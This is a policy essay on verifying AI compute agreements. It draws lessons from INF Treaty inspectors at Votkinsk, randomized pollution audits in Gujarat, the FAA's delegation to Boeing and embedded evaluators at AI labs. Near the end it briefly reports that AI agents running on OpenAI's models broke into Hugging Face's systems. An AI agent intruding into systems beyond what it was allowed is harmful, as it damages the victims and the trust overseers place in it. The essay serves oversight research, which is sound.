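Companies have blocked inspections over secrets before. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. He would limit AI inspectors to the largest clusters and have them check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitors. They would not need to see a model or its code. These limits address much of the worry that counting chips and checking seals would expose secrets, but less of the same worry about checking workloads.

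The right to refuse inspectors would help too. Suppose an agency had 100 inspectors, including 25 Americans and 25 Chinese. If the United States and China each refused the other's nationals, each would still have 75 acceptable inspectors. However, China might doubt reports about American sites because no Chinese inspector would have seen the sites. The agency could have Chinese staff at its headquarters review those reports, with sensitive details removed.

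Leaks would be harder to punish at an international agency than at a national one, because staff of international organizations usually have legal immunity for their official work. The agency can dismiss an inspector who passes on secrets, but a court may not be able to try her unless the agency waives that immunity. The treaty could require a waiver whenever an independent panel finds good evidence of a leak.

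The agency might also struggle to find qualified people from outside the leading AI countries. This is a serious problem for workload checks, because most people who have trained very large models work for a few American and Chinese companies. For the other tasks, the agency could hire data-center technicians, who work in many countries. The IAEA runs traineeships in safeguards, and an AI agency could do the same for engineers from countries without a leading AI company. Trainees could learn the routine work within months. A smaller group of specialists, including Americans and Chinese, could design the workload checks together and publish the methods for outsiders to test.

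## National inspectors with contractors at a rival's factory: Votkinsk

Two rivals can also inspect each other without an international agency or staff from neutral countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. From July 1988, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Most of the Americans worked for a private company.

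### What the inspectors could see

The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, a missile that the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, so the inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimeters inside a sealed canister.

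The US government created the On-Site Inspection Agency within the Defense Department to carry out the treaty. According to the agency's official history, up to 30 inspectors could watch the factory gate around the clock for as long as 13 years and patrol the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, but they couldn't go inside. At first, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors. They monitored every vehicle that left and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, with Soviet escorts present. The treaty also let them pull the railcar through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the second stage without opening anything. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened.

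Eight openings would have been a reasonable deterrent even without the X-rays. If the factory shipped 60 missiles a year and 10 were banned, eight random openings would find at least one of the 10 about 79% of the time. If only one was banned, the chance would fall to 13%, but one extra missile wouldn't have changed the military balance much.

At Magna, the United States had to declare any vehicle carrying something at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, the banned American missile. Those vehicles had to leave by a special road, where Soviet inspectors measured the cargo with a tape and a rod. The Soviets could also watch the other 400 to 500 vehicles that entered and left each week, but most were too small to matter.

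Compute inspectors would have to search even small vehicles, because a van can carry several servers full of AI chips. They would also have to check traffic in both directions, since an operator could cheat by bringing in undeclared chips or by taking declared ones away. Inspectors at a data center would therefore need to do more searches than inspectors at Votkinsk did, although each search would be simpler.

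### Reports and the X-ray dispute

The inspectors recorded their measurements on forms both sides had agreed on and compiled them into a monthly report. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, the American team leader and a Soviet escort signed it. Each side kept an original. The Soviets could add comments, but they couldn't stop the Americans from reporting a measurement to Washington.

UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that US–Soviet treaties set up joint bodies to discuss compliance. The INF Treaty's body, the Special Verification Commission, met in Geneva and spent much of its first 18 months on the two gates. It had no neutral judge, so if the two governments disagreed, they had to keep negotiating or leave the dispute unresolved.

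The most serious dispute was about CargoScan, which the Americans finished installing in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how it stored images on magnetic tape. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) describes a more basic worry, that X-rays might reveal secrets about the SS-25.

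On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the Soviets wouldn't let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. On March 9, the Soviets said they were taking it away. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

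Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and each government sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they had agreed on changes to the operating procedures that met Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. The machine was in regular use by the end of March, almost two years after the treaty took effect.

When the Soviets refused the X-ray, Peterson could open the canister instead. Compute inspectors would need a similar fallback if an operator objected to a network tap or a workload check. The agreement could require the operator to leave the disputed chips switched off until experts settle the matter, so that the operator can't finish a training run in the meantime.

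### The agency's team and the contractor's team

The contractor was Hughes Technical Services Company, part of the defense company Hughes Aircraft. A small task force under the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended using contractors, partly because its leader had instructions to keep the new agency's staff to a minimum. The job also involved living at the site for long periods, so it was hard to fill with officers on temporary assignments.

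The sources differ slightly on the makeup of the team. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union*, published in June 1988 before Hughes had finished recruiting, put the planned team at 25 Hughes employees and five military representatives. According to the agency's history, Hughes could provide up to 23 of the 30 inspectors and had 23 there by mid-September. *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (Trembley, 1990), an Air Force officer's thesis, gives five officers and about 23 contractors. So the government had five to seven people there, and Hughes supplied roughly three-quarters of the team or more.

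The government provided the site commander, his deputy and treaty specialists. They led the team and had specific responsibilities for dealing with Soviet officials. Hughes supplied engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, medical staff and cooks to operate and maintain the site. It also bought supplies and managed the warehouse, while the government provided the monitoring equipment and most of the transport.

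Hughes employees also did a lot of the watching. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, wrote that every inspector took several 12-hour shifts a week monitoring traffic from the factory, on top of their other duties. Jerry Porter, who led the Hughes team, told the Los Angeles Times that he had passed over some better technicians in favor of patient, personable people. That was probably sensible, since 30 people had to live on about two and a half acres and ask a day in advance to leave.

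Hughes had little reason to go easy on the Soviets, because the US Air Force paid for its work and the factory had no influence over the contract. Hughes did have a reason to want the monitoring to continue, but it didn't decide whether the Soviets had broken the treaty. The closest thing to a revolving door was on the American side. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* mentions that George Connell, one of the first site commanders, later became a vice president at the defense company Raytheon, where he ran its work on another disarmament program. The prospect of such a job gives officers no reason to favor the inspected side, but an agency should worry about it when its officers supervise a contractor that might hire them.

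A compute inspectorate would have to choose its contractor more carefully than the United States did at Votkinsk. Hughes made missiles and military electronics, but it didn't compete with the Votkinsk factory for customers. An American cloud or chip company inspecting a Chinese data center would learn about a commercial rival. The inspectorate could exclude companies that sell AI, chips or computing power, and hire an engineering or security firm instead.

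Relying on a contractor also delayed the start of normal operations. The Air Force awarded the contract in June 1988, after the treaty had taken effect, and the first Hughes staff didn't arrive until mid-August. Until then the agency took its own inspectors off other work and rotated teams every 15 days. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) concluded that future treaties would need trained inspectors and linguists four to six months before taking effect, and enough money to start preparing before ratification.

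### Who paid

The agency's history values the Hughes contract at $1.8 million, but that was probably only the initial award. The Los Angeles Times reported $1.6 million for the first two months and up to $24.1 million if the Air Force extended the contract to five years. The larger figure comes to $4.8 million a year, or about $210,000 a year for each of the 23 places.

The treaty required the side being inspected to build the housing and the inspecting side to pay for it. The Soviets chose a $1.6 million apartment complex in a Utah suburb, with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans got dormitories beside the factory, along with a sauna. Each side also paid for its own monitoring equipment. Trembley cites an estimate of $12.4 million for the American equipment, not counting research, and over $10 million more to install and run the site for about its first year.

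Despite the rule that inspectors paid their own way, the United States spent more on hosting the Soviets than on inspecting them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the costs to the United States in 1990 dollars:

| | Inspecting at Votkinsk | Hosting at Magna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up | $45–50 million | $105–110 million |
| Each year | $10–20 million | $20–30 million |

The visitors needed escorts whenever they left their quarters, translators at all times, and guards to protect them and stop them from spying. The plant also needed a new two-mile double fence and a new road, and its employees needed security training. Hughes's contract would have been about a quarter to a half of the yearly cost at Votkinsk, so switching between contractors and civil servants would have changed the total cost much less than closing one of the gates.

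A country that agrees to inspections of its data centers should therefore budget for hosting inspections as well as conducting them. The agreement would also have to specify whether the government or the operator pays for escorts. Hercules, the private company that owned the Magna plant, cooperated after what the agency's director called a difficult start. GAO recommended letting American companies respond to treaty proposals that affect their property, and AI companies would surely demand the same.

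### Which decisions a contractor can't make

US law limits what agencies can contract out. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Such functions involve exercising government authority or making decisions that bind the government, including decisions about foreign policy. Gathering information for officials and giving them advice normally don't count.

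Only government employees may perform inherently governmental functions. Guidance from the White House procurement office in 2011 lists inspection services as "closely associated" with those functions. An agency can hire contractors to inspect, but it has to supervise them closely enough that officials still make the decisions.

This law came ten years after Hughes won its contract, but the division of work at Votkinsk mostly fits it. Hughes staff could watch the gate and run the equipment. When the Soviets refused the X-ray, an Army officer decided what to demand and declared that the Soviets had violated American rights.

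For a data center, the work could divide like this:

| Task | A contractor could | An official would have to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | Read serial numbers and list every mismatch | Decide whether a mismatch is a violation |
| Checking seals and cameras | Install and service them, and photograph damage | Accuse the operator of tampering |
| Watching the gate | Scan cargo and keep the log | Insist on opening a crate when the host objects |
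| Checking workloads | Re-run sampled jobs and compare the results | Accept or reject the operator's explanation |
| Visiting a suspected hidden site | Analyze power data and satellite images | Demand the visit and lead the team |

Software could choose which chips and jobs to sample, using a random method that officials had approved. If a contractor chose them at its discretion, it could steer a visit away from a problem without making a formal decision.

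Contractors can also end up making decisions by leaving things out of their reports. A technician who sees a broken seal, assumes a cleaner broke it and doesn't report it has in effect cleared the operator. The inspectorate could require contractors to log every discrepancy, however minor, and send officials the raw records at the same time as the summary. It would also need officials who understood the records, because those who didn't would sign whatever the contractor wrote.

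A team with only five officials would struggle to supervise every shift. To keep one on duty at all times, each would have to cover about 34 hours a week, leaving little time for meetings with the host or for leave. Most of the work at a data center gate would be routine, so an on-call official might be enough at night. Workload checks would need closer supervision because they involve more judgment and more valuable secrets.

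This rule binds only the American government. Chinese inspectors in the United States would work under Chinese law, and the line between a state agency and a company may be less clear in China. A treaty could require both sides to put a government official in charge of every team and limit the number of contractors.

### The argument over three or seven inspections

Governments may care more about how often inspectors come than about who employs them. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven.

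They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Disagreements about inspection procedures were also an obstacle. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The Soviets also saw every extra visit as another chance for the Americans to spy.

A quota on visits can matter more than the inspectors' skill. Suppose a country has 50 declared data centers and is cheating at one of them. Inspectors who never miss anything but can visit only five randomly chosen sites a year have a 10% chance of catching it. Inspectors who overlook half of all violations but can visit 20 sites have a 20% chance. Good intelligence about where to look would help both groups, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of more visits.

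The INF Treaty also set quotas for inspections away from the two permanent gates. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. The Soviets had declared 117 sites, so if the Americans chose at random, a site had about a 17% chance of a visit in each of the first three years. A falling quota made sense for missiles that both sides were destroying, but it would be a mistake for data centers because both countries keep building more of them. Negotiators could set the quota as a share of declared sites or chips so that it grows with the industry.

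### How the inspections ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years. Americans stayed at Votkinsk because another treaty, START, let them monitor the long-range missiles made there, but they left when START expired in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year but no permanent monitoring at factory gates.

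The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having developed a banned missile, which Russia denied. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia formally suspended them in August 2022. Ritter, a member of the first Votkinsk team, notes in his opinion piece *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* that the suspension came just after President Biden had called for new arms control talks. Russia suspended its participation in the whole treaty in 2023. The legal right to inspect ended when New START expired on February 5, 2026.

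Inspectors can go only where a treaty lets them, and the two governments no longer wanted the same things from the treaties. Who employed the inspectors had nothing to do with these endings. Using contractors makes it easier to shrink a team when a treaty ends, but the people who know the work may be gone by the next treaty. The US government avoided some of that loss in 1998 by merging the On-Site Inspection Agency into a larger defense agency, which kept experienced staff for other treaties.

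### A Votkinsk for American and Chinese data centers

The United States and China could set up this kind of inspection faster than an international agency, because only two governments would have to agree. Each would trust its own inspectors, and neither could cripple the other's inspections by paying its dues late. They could start with one very large data center on each side. Under the INF Treaty, the first teams arrived seven months after the signing, although negotiating the treaty had taken years.

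Reciprocity would help protect the inspectors. According to the agency's history, whatever happened at Votkinsk affected Magna, and vice versa, so a country that harassed its visitors could expect the same treatment for its own people. This works only if both sides want the inspections to continue.

Cost would limit how many permanent gates the two countries could have. Trembley quotes a White House official's estimate that monitoring one factory on each side under START would cost $500 million over 15 years. The countries may be able to afford that for a few giant data centers, but they would need occasional visits for the rest. They would also need other countries to cooperate, because American and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

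Inspectors would also learn much less from monitoring only the gate of a data center than they did at a missile factory. A banned missile had to leave Votkinsk to be useful, but an AI model can be used inside the building, so inspectors would also have to count chips and check workloads. The CargoScan dispute was about a machine that measured the length of a rocket stage, and a check that involves a company's code would probably cause much worse disputes.

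Suspicions of spying would be worse if the inspectors worked for the military. In the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, Congress concluded that placing the On-Site Inspection Agency in the Defense Department had been efficient and had protected sensitive assets. This placement made sense for missile bases, which the department already ran. Most AI data centers belong to private companies, so a civilian agency with some military help would probably be more acceptable to them, and perhaps to China.

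Daley suggests a more modest agreement, in which each country declares training runs above a certain size in advance and lets the other monitor them. Neither country would have to stop its runs. A joint secretariat would compare computing records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. He thinks this could appeal to rivals who expect to stay fairly close. It would appeal much less to a country that expected a short lead to become permanent, because declaring its runs in advance would lose it part of its advantage.

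He also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to keep. More access reveals more secrets, and better AI tools can extract more from the same records. This is a good reason to keep the people who see workload records separate from those who count chips. The two governments could have national officials and contract technicians count the chips and monitor the gates, while the joint secretariat runs the workload checks on sealed equipment that reveals only the agreed result.

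## Inspectors chosen and paid by the inspected firm: Gujarat factories and Boeing

The contractor at Votkinsk answered to the US government, and the factory had no say over its contract. By contrast, companies usually choose and pay their own private inspectors, and can replace them the next year. Financial auditors work this way, as do firms that check food safety and carbon offsets. Some AI companies also pay the outsiders who evaluate their models.

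A field experiment in India measured how much this arrangement distorts inspectors' reports and tested a fix. Boeing's arrangement is more extreme because its own employees do some of the government's inspection work.

### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, responded to weak government inspections by requiring highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the later experiment hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled the wastewater and boiler smoke. They sent their report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

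The court added safeguards against the conflict of interest. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees and needed a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A compute inspectorate that relied on accredited auditors would probably have similar rules.

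These rules didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the required samples, since taking and analyzing them all would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

The researchers sent independent teams to take the same measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. False readings were especially common for particulates (soot and dust). According to J-PAL, a research network that Duflo directs, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have looked more suspicious.

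The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely used them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, but it lost the case.

### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the old one:

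| | Ordinary system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Because auditors were assigned at random, a factory couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The central pool paid auditors the same amount whatever they reported, and the fee was high enough to cover proper sampling and a small profit. Research funding paid for the pool, but the researchers proposed charging the factories in a permanent version, which would make it a pooled levy.

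Engineering colleges did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. They were certified to audit a different class of factories, so they had no reason to compete for the auditors' clients. Auditors knew that each visit had a one-in-five chance of a back-check, but not which visits would be checked. Those odds made habitual cheating risky, since an auditor who falsified ten visits would have about an 89% chance of at least one back-check.

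In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to their accuracy. To measure accuracy, they took the difference between each auditor's readings and the back-checks, divided it by how much the back-check readings normally varied, and averaged the results across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

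As published, this formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. An inspectorate that paid auditors for accurate chip counts should penalize each error separately. Otherwise an auditor who overlooked one missing chip and wrongly reported another as missing could get a perfect score.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report false compliance, cutting the share of such readings from 29% to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

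The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% cut in emissions. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions. They had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once.

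Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, estimated that the new system cost an extra $400 or so per factory per year for proper audits and about $180 for back-checks. They valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,300 per factory, but called these estimates tentative and couldn't rule out that the system had no net benefit for society.

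The same team also tested whether more government inspections would help. In one group of factories, recently retired staff of the regulator raised the average number of inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per factory per year. The regulator cited these factories more than twice as often as the others, but it didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In the team's preliminary analysis, pollution didn't fall significantly either.

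This qualifies the arms-control argument for a larger quota of visits, because operators have little reason to stop cheating unless someone acts on what the inspectors find.

### Limits of the experiment

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, and the researchers found some evidence that it helped on its own. That evidence is weaker than the main result because they didn't randomize which auditors got accuracy pay.

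Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, back-checks would do little, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Without back-checks, a higher fee wouldn't prevent bribes. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors too little money to take the samples. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested which part an inspectorate with a small budget could drop.

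The new system also didn't clearly get more factories to submit audits. Each year, roughly 30% of its factories submitted no audit, and many went unpunished. Undeclared data centers would be a similar problem, and a better auditor wouldn't solve it.

Auditors in both systems made appointments, so a factory could run its pollution-control equipment on the day of a visit. The researchers also assigned the auditors and handled the money themselves, and a factory might find it easier to influence a local official who did those jobs permanently.

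No one seems to have independently replicated the study, and the team warns that the findings may not apply to other industries. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment and back-checks in January 2015. In J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo welcomed the statewide use of "key components" of the system, which may not mean all of it. The team recommended that the regulator fix the fee and ask for proof of payment, which could let factories keep paying their auditors directly. Direct payment is probably fine as long as factories can't choose the auditor.

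### How Boeing's employees work for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design and confirm that each finished airplane matches it. Since 1958 Congress has let the agency delegate some of this work to qualified private people. Under the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, a company runs a unit of its own employees who inspect, test and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. According to *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a March 2019 hearing, 79 organizations had this authority.

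For a new Boeing model, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Boeing and the FAA agree on which rules the design must meet and how Boeing will show that it meets them.
2. The FAA decides which items to review itself, usually the new or risky ones, and leaves others to Boeing's unit.
3. Boeing's ordinary engineers design the airplane and produce the test data.
4. Members of the unit check the data and approve the items the FAA has delegated. The FAA supervises them and can take items back or hand over more.
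5. The FAA approves the whole design. Boeing then builds the airplanes, and either the unit or an FAA inspector issues an airworthiness certificate for each one.

Members of the unit legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. They depend more on the firm they inspect than the Gujarat auditors did, because an auditor who upset one factory could look for other clients.

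### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor reading had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the airplane's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had originally kept the review of MCAS for itself. Its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told senators at the 2019 hearing that the agency later handed the review to Boeing's unit, once it was comfortable that the unit had the necessary expertise.

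The most detailed inquiry was the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff. Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted the airplane finished quickly. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

Business Jet Traveler summarizes several cases from the House inquiry in which unit members failed to pass safety information to the FAA. Some concerns they raised inside Boeing in 2016 never reached the agency and didn't lead to adequate design changes. The inquiry also criticized Boeing for not disclosing a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, when federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four. Boeing had no legal duty to report the result.

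A later Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers describes a more direct conflict, in which one man was responsible both for testing engines on behalf of the FAA and for preparing the same engines to pass.

The FAA's own staff sometimes gave in to pressure too. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* says the House inquiry faulted the agency for siding with Boeing against its own inspectors' recommendations. The agency's supervision of delegated work had been weak for years. Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who had reported in 2015 that this supervision wasn't based on risk. Congress still told the FAA in the fall of 2018 to make full use of delegation.

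### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve each new member of a unit that helps certify aircraft designs. It also makes it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the agency. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA can't delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

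The act left the unit members on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had made retaliation harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough decisions. A government that wanted to use operators' employees as compute inspectors could guard against such retaliation by setting their pay itself and requiring companies to get its consent before dismissing them.

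### Who signs for new airplanes in 2026

The FAA never revoked Boeing's whole authorization, and in May 2025 renewed it for three years. However, the agency took over the last step in production, issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new airplane. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after Boeing had problems with production quality.

In August 2023, FAA officials tried to give this step back to Boeing. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

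FAA inspectors were signing off on every new 737 MAX during those years, so a government employee had presumably approved this one. The cabin wall would have hidden the missing bolts by the final inspection. An independent compute inspector could miss defects in the same way if she saw only finished racks and never watched technicians open them.

In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue the certificates every other week. The FAA (2026) said in July that its inspections and Boeing's had produced comparable findings on production quality over eight months. It therefore let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from July 20, while FAA inspectors continue to audit production.

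This test was sensible and resembled the rotation of bank examiners that revealed how lenient state examiners were. But Boeing knew about the comparison and stood to regain its authority if the results matched. Auditors in Gujarat also reported more honestly when they knew someone was checking. The FAA's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the results were. Random back-checks of airplanes that Boeing has already approved would show whether it has maintained its standards since the trial ended.

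### The cost of doing without delegates

At the 2019 hearing, Elwell said that without delegation the FAA would need "roughly 10,000 more employees" and about $1.8 billion. The transcript doesn't show whether this was a yearly cost, but Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019) reported it as yearly. That seems right, because $180,000 per employee is a plausible annual cost for an engineer, including overheads.

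Elwell gave this estimate while defending the system, and he didn't explain how the FAA had calculated it. The estimate also covers replacing every delegate at every company. An agency can instead take back just the most important work, as the FAA did when it issued the certificates for new 737 MAXs itself for almost six years.

### Expertise, speed and price

Defenders of delegation say that the people who build a complicated machine understand it best. View from the Wing says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Elwell told the senators that European regulators rely on delegation even more. He also pointed to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death in over 90 million flights during the previous decade. Delegation can also save time, because a company that approves some items itself has more control over its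 schedule.

Both groups had the expertise to find problems. Some of Boeing's unit members had noticed problems, but the FAA didn't hear about them. The auditors in Gujarat were qualified to measure pollution and did it far more honestly once their pay no longer depended on the factory. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse were independent of the plant but didn't understand what they were seeing. An inspectorate needs people who can recognize a problem and who won't suffer for reporting it.

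The savings in time and money are real, but some come from doing less inspection. Audits in Gujarat were cheap partly because auditors skipped measurements. A company that controls its own schedule can also pressure the employees who might delay it.

Delegation has still worked for most aircraft, probably because a manufacturer has its own reasons to find dangerous defects. A crash is public, kills passengers and can cost the manufacturer a lot of money. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

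Polluting factories don't have the same incentive, because most of the harm falls on other people. A data center operator that wanted to hide chips would be in a similar position. It would benefit from an inspector who missed them, and there might never be an accident to expose the mistake. Boeing's record is therefore a poor reason to trust operators with their own inspections.

### What would have to change for compute

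Operators' employees could still help, for example by documenting repairs so that a government inspector didn't have to be present for each one. An operator could designate technicians, approved by the inspectorate, to record each replacement on video and lock the old chip in a sealed cabinet. An inspector could visit once a month, compare the chips in the cabinet with the log and check a random sample of the new ones. The technicians would only be collecting evidence, so an official could catch a false entry later.

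This arrangement would be much less acceptable under a treaty between rivals. The United States probably wouldn't trust a Chinese company's employees to report on their employer, whatever the law said about interference, and China would feel the same way about an American company's employees. But even if foreign inspectors did every count, the operator's technicians could still do the repairs and keep the log for the inspectors to check.

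Private auditors could do more if governments copied the Gujarat reforms, although random assignment works best when there are many auditors and many firms to audit. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working. Perhaps only a handful of firms could check AI workloads, and there are so few large operators that auditors would repeatedly be assigned to the same ones.

Like the EU's testing bodies, auditors chosen by lottery might still be lenient with an operator in the hope of selling it other services. The inspectorate would therefore have to ban auditors from selling such services to any operator they might inspect, and pay them enough to make up for the lost business.

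Back-checks would be easier in some ways for chips than for pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, so two readings could differ even if the auditor was honest. Because serial numbers don't change, a single back-check could prove that an auditor had reported a missing chip as present. But an operator might move chips in or out between the two visits, so the second team should arrive within a day or two. For workload checks, the operator would have to preserve the sampled data so that the second team could test the same job.

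The back-checkers also need to be hard to bribe. Duflo and colleagues warn that when back-checks are rarer, a corrupt auditor has fewer people to bribe and gains more from each bribe, because each check counts for more. An inspectorate therefore shouldn't try to save money by combining very few back-checks with very large penalties.

They also mention a test from economic theory in which an employer secretly puts an extra $20 in a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought the equivalent would be impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to get factories to pollute more. It would be easy with chips, because the inspectorate could add a few invented serial numbers to the list that an auditor has to check. An auditor who reported all of those chips as present couldn't have looked for them. This would work better against laziness than against collusion,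 because an operator who saw the list would recognize the invented numbers and could warn the auditor.

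## Outside evaluators at AI companies in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies and study their models and how they manage risks. This is not a compute inspector's job, but the companies had to answer similar questions with almost no law to follow. They had to decide who would pay the evaluators, who would choose them, and what they could see and publish.

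The promises followed a security breach in July, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

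### METR at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested AI models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

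Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it agrees with the removals, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

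Anthropic plans three levels of access, and so far METR is the only evaluator at the top:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named yet |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

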